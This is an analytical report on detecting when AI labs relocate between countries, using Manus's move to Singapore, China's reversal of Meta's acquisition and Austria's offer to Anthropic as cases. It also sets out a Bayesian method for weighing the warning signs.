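Manus became famous in March 2025, and in April the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), the company then quickly cut itself off from China by closing its offices in Wuhan and Beijing, dismissing its Chinese employees except for a core team, and blocking Chinese users from its website. The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team* relays a report that the three founders had moved to Singapore in May. City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*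 (2025) reports that one of them, Zhang Tao, confirmed the new headquarters at a conference there.

| Sign | When it happened | When outsiders could know |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore company | August 2023 | August 2023, from the register |
| American lead investor | April 2025 | April 2025 |
| Founders living abroad | May 2025 | July 2025 |
| New headquarters | By 18 June 2025 | 18 June 2025 |
| Singapore job advertisements | By early July 2025 | Early July 2025 |
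| Core staff moved, others dismissed | By early July 2025 | 8 July 2025 |
| Chinese social media accounts cleared | By 11 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 |

The first strong sign was the change of lead investor, about two months before the company confirmed its new headquarters. The founders moved next, but outsiders seem to have learned of this only when the company was already closing its Chinese team, so an analyst relying on press reports would have seen the signs out of order. Job advertisements, which ought to give early warning, appeared too late to add much.

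HeyGen, an AI video company, also changed investors when it moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles. TMTPost reports that the company asked its Chinese backers to sell their stakes to American investors. A change of investors is probably a more useful sign of relocation for Chinese companies than for American ones, because American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI give Chinese start-ups a reason to look less Chinese. American labs already have many foreign shareholders and have no similar reason to change investors.

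Manus's own explanation gave little sign that it was relocating. TechNode (2025) reports that on 8 July the company told a Chinese news outlet it had adjusted some teams to work more efficiently. By then it had moved more than 40 of its roughly 120 employees in China to Singapore. These were its main technical staff, and it was dismissing most of the others. Its leadership and core research had both moved, and the legal structure was ready.

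#### Beijing's response

China took no visible action until Meta announced in late December 2025 that it was buying Manus. The law firm Withers notes that Meta promised to end all Chinese ownership of Manus and wind down its remaining business in China. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 it would check whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment.

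Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that China's commerce ministry was asking whether moving Manus's staff and technology to Singapore had needed an export licence. That suggests Manus hadn't applied for one, in which case an analyst waiting for a licence application would have missed the move.

In March, Chinese officials called Xiao Hong and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country (Quartz, 2026). Their former colleagues, meanwhile, kept working in Meta's Singapore offices. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus in "a one-line statement" (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

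China ordered Meta's acquisition of Manus undone four months after it closed. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says this was the first completed deal that China had ordered undone under its 2021 rules on the security of foreign investment. The order referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company, apparently so that a Singaporean address would make no difference. O'Melveny's lawyers advise treating any AI company with Chinese origins as still within Beijing's reach, wherever it is now based.

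Undoing the deal took over three months. Meta blocked Manus staff from its internal data systems from the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, some of the earlier investors bought Manus back for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reports that the Chinese technology company Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. By early September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). In October, Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026) described the company as competing in the Chinese market again.

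Manus's lead investor was the first strong sign that the company was leaving China, and that sign pointed back to China when the country reversed the sale. It's less clear how much of the research team will return. Manus may end up with Chinese owners and engineers in Singapore, which would make it about as hard to assign to one country as DeepMind.

Beijing must have known about Manus's move months before it acted. Manus had publicly announced its new headquarters, and its layoffs were in the news exactly six months before the ministry said anything. Chinese officials may have tolerated the move as long as no American company owned Manus, or they may have lacked a suitable rule. They now have one in the new outbound investment regulation. Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) dates its approval to 17 April, ten days before the Manus order, and it took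 effect on 1 July. Morgan Lewis' *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026) explains that it covers moving a Chinese company's structure offshore, which some lawyers call a "Singapore Wash". The regulation gives the next company that tries this more reason to hide the early steps.

### Austria's offer to Anthropic

On 28 June 2026 the Austrian government released a letter from its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology. Pröll proposed that the EU explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" within its borders. In *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, Stanciuc (2026) traces the letter to the American export order of 12 June.

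Pröll offered legal certainty, access to the European market, capital and suitable values. He didn't explain how the plan would work and accepted that people would doubt it, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

The letter offered little that Anthropic lacked. The company could already raise money from foreign investors and sell in the EU without moving there. It could not easily have replaced its compute in Europe, and Pröll mentioned no chips, sites or electricity.

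The immediate motive also disappeared quickly when the United States withdrew its controls on 30 June, two days after the letter became public. On 1 July, *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* (Knudsen, 2026) reported both the return of access and the European invitation.

The offer seems to have come to nothing. Over the next five months Anthropic tied itself more closely to the United States by signing the White House Accord and listing on Nasdaq. It registered its shares on Form S-1, the usual form for American companies; most foreign companies use Form F-1. No asset, employee or legal entity is publicly known to have moved to the EU because of the offer, though a small transfer could have gone unreported. A new European subsidiary would have been weak evidence of a move, because Anthropic already had one in Ireland to serve European customers.

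An invitation like this is evidence of what the host wants. If the lab responded by committing money, for example to a lease for a research team or a contract for a training site, that would be evidence of its own plans.

### Turning signs into a probability

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a sign with what an analyst believed before seeing it. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often labs relocate. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

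odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier a sign is if the lab is leaving than if it is staying. Suppose an analyst starts with a 1% chance that a lab is leaving, or odds of 1 to 99. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 20 changes the odds to 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%.

To put the same calculation in whole numbers, suppose that 10 of 1,000 labs are leaving. If the sign appears at 60% of the labs that are leaving and 3% of those that are staying, it appears at 6 of the first group and about 30 of the second. Only 6 of the 36 labs showing the sign are leaving, or about one in six. Although the sign is strong, most of the alarms are false because so few labs leave.

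A sign that is equally likely whether or not a lab is relocating has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of relocation at 1%. Opening a sales office in Tokyo has a ratio close to 1, since any successful lab would do it.

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. Suppose the 17% comes from a leaked plan to reincorporate within a year, and a lab serious about the plan would be one-tenth as likely as other labs to let the year pass without sending shareholders a proposal. If the year ends with no proposal, the odds that the lab is relocating fall from 20:99 to 2:99, and the probability drops to 2%.

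#### Signs with the same cause

An analyst can multiply likelihood ratios only if each sign adds information that the others don't already provide. In June 2026 an analyst watching Anthropic would have seen the American order, then Austria's letter, then headlines about a European home for the company. If each sign seemed three times as likely from a lab about to leave as from one that was staying, multiplying the ratios would give 27 and raise the probability of a move from 1% to 21%.

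That would be wrong, because the order led to both the letter and the headlines. Austria would have had the same reason to write whether or not Anthropic was planning anything. Once the analyst has counted the order, the letter and the headlines each have a ratio of about 1, and the probability should be roughly 3%.

The correct ratio for a second sign B, after a first sign A, is

P(B given A and leaving) / P(B given A and staying)

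Counting signs separately overstates the evidence when one decision by the lab produced several of them. A large lease in London makes job advertisements there almost certain, whatever the lab intends, so the advertisements add little once the lease is known. At Manus, the layoffs, closed offices and deleted accounts all followed from one decision to leave China. It's safer to group signs by likely cause and count only the strongest in each group, although this loses a little information.

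The starting probability is also a guess. If eight labs had operated for five years without any relocating, that would be 40 lab-years with no cases. A common statistical rule divides three by the number of observations to get an upper limit, which here is 7.5% a year, so the record would fit a true rate of 1% or one several times higher. The likelihood ratios are also uncertain, because there are so few past moves to learn from. With a ratio of 5 instead of 20, the answer would be about 5%, and with 50 it would be 34%. A government could use these figures to decide whether to ask a lab some questions, but they are much too rough to justify freezing its accounts.

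### What the watchlist misses

Gradual relocation is the easiest kind to overlook. If the share of a lab's core researchers working abroad starts at 10% and rises by five points a year, it reaches 25% after three years and 50% after eight without ever triggering an alarm set for a ten-point annual rise. Each year's change looks like ordinary growth. Comparing each year with a fixed starting point, such as 2025, catches this better than comparing it with the year before, as long as someone keeps consistent records.

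Founders who start again elsewhere leave even fewer signs. Fortune (2026) predicts that the Manus order will encourage Chinese founders to set up abroad from the beginning, so that they have no Chinese offices to close or ownership to restructure. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing is considering requiring Chinese AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, and that Moonshot and ByteDance have received warnings. Such a rule would give founders another reason to leave early. For American labs, the closest thing to a warning sign would be several senior people from the same training team resigning within a few months, followed by a large funding round abroad.

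The most serious gap in what outsiders can observe is where a lab trains its models. Satellite images can show a data centre's size and cooling equipment but not whose model is running inside, and a hyperscaler may rent parts of one site to several customers. A lab could train its next model in another country without outsiders learning of it for months. Copying the finished weights to a foreign server would leave no public trace. The US government could close part of this gap by requiring the cloud companies, most of which are American, to tell it where each lab's largest training runs take place.
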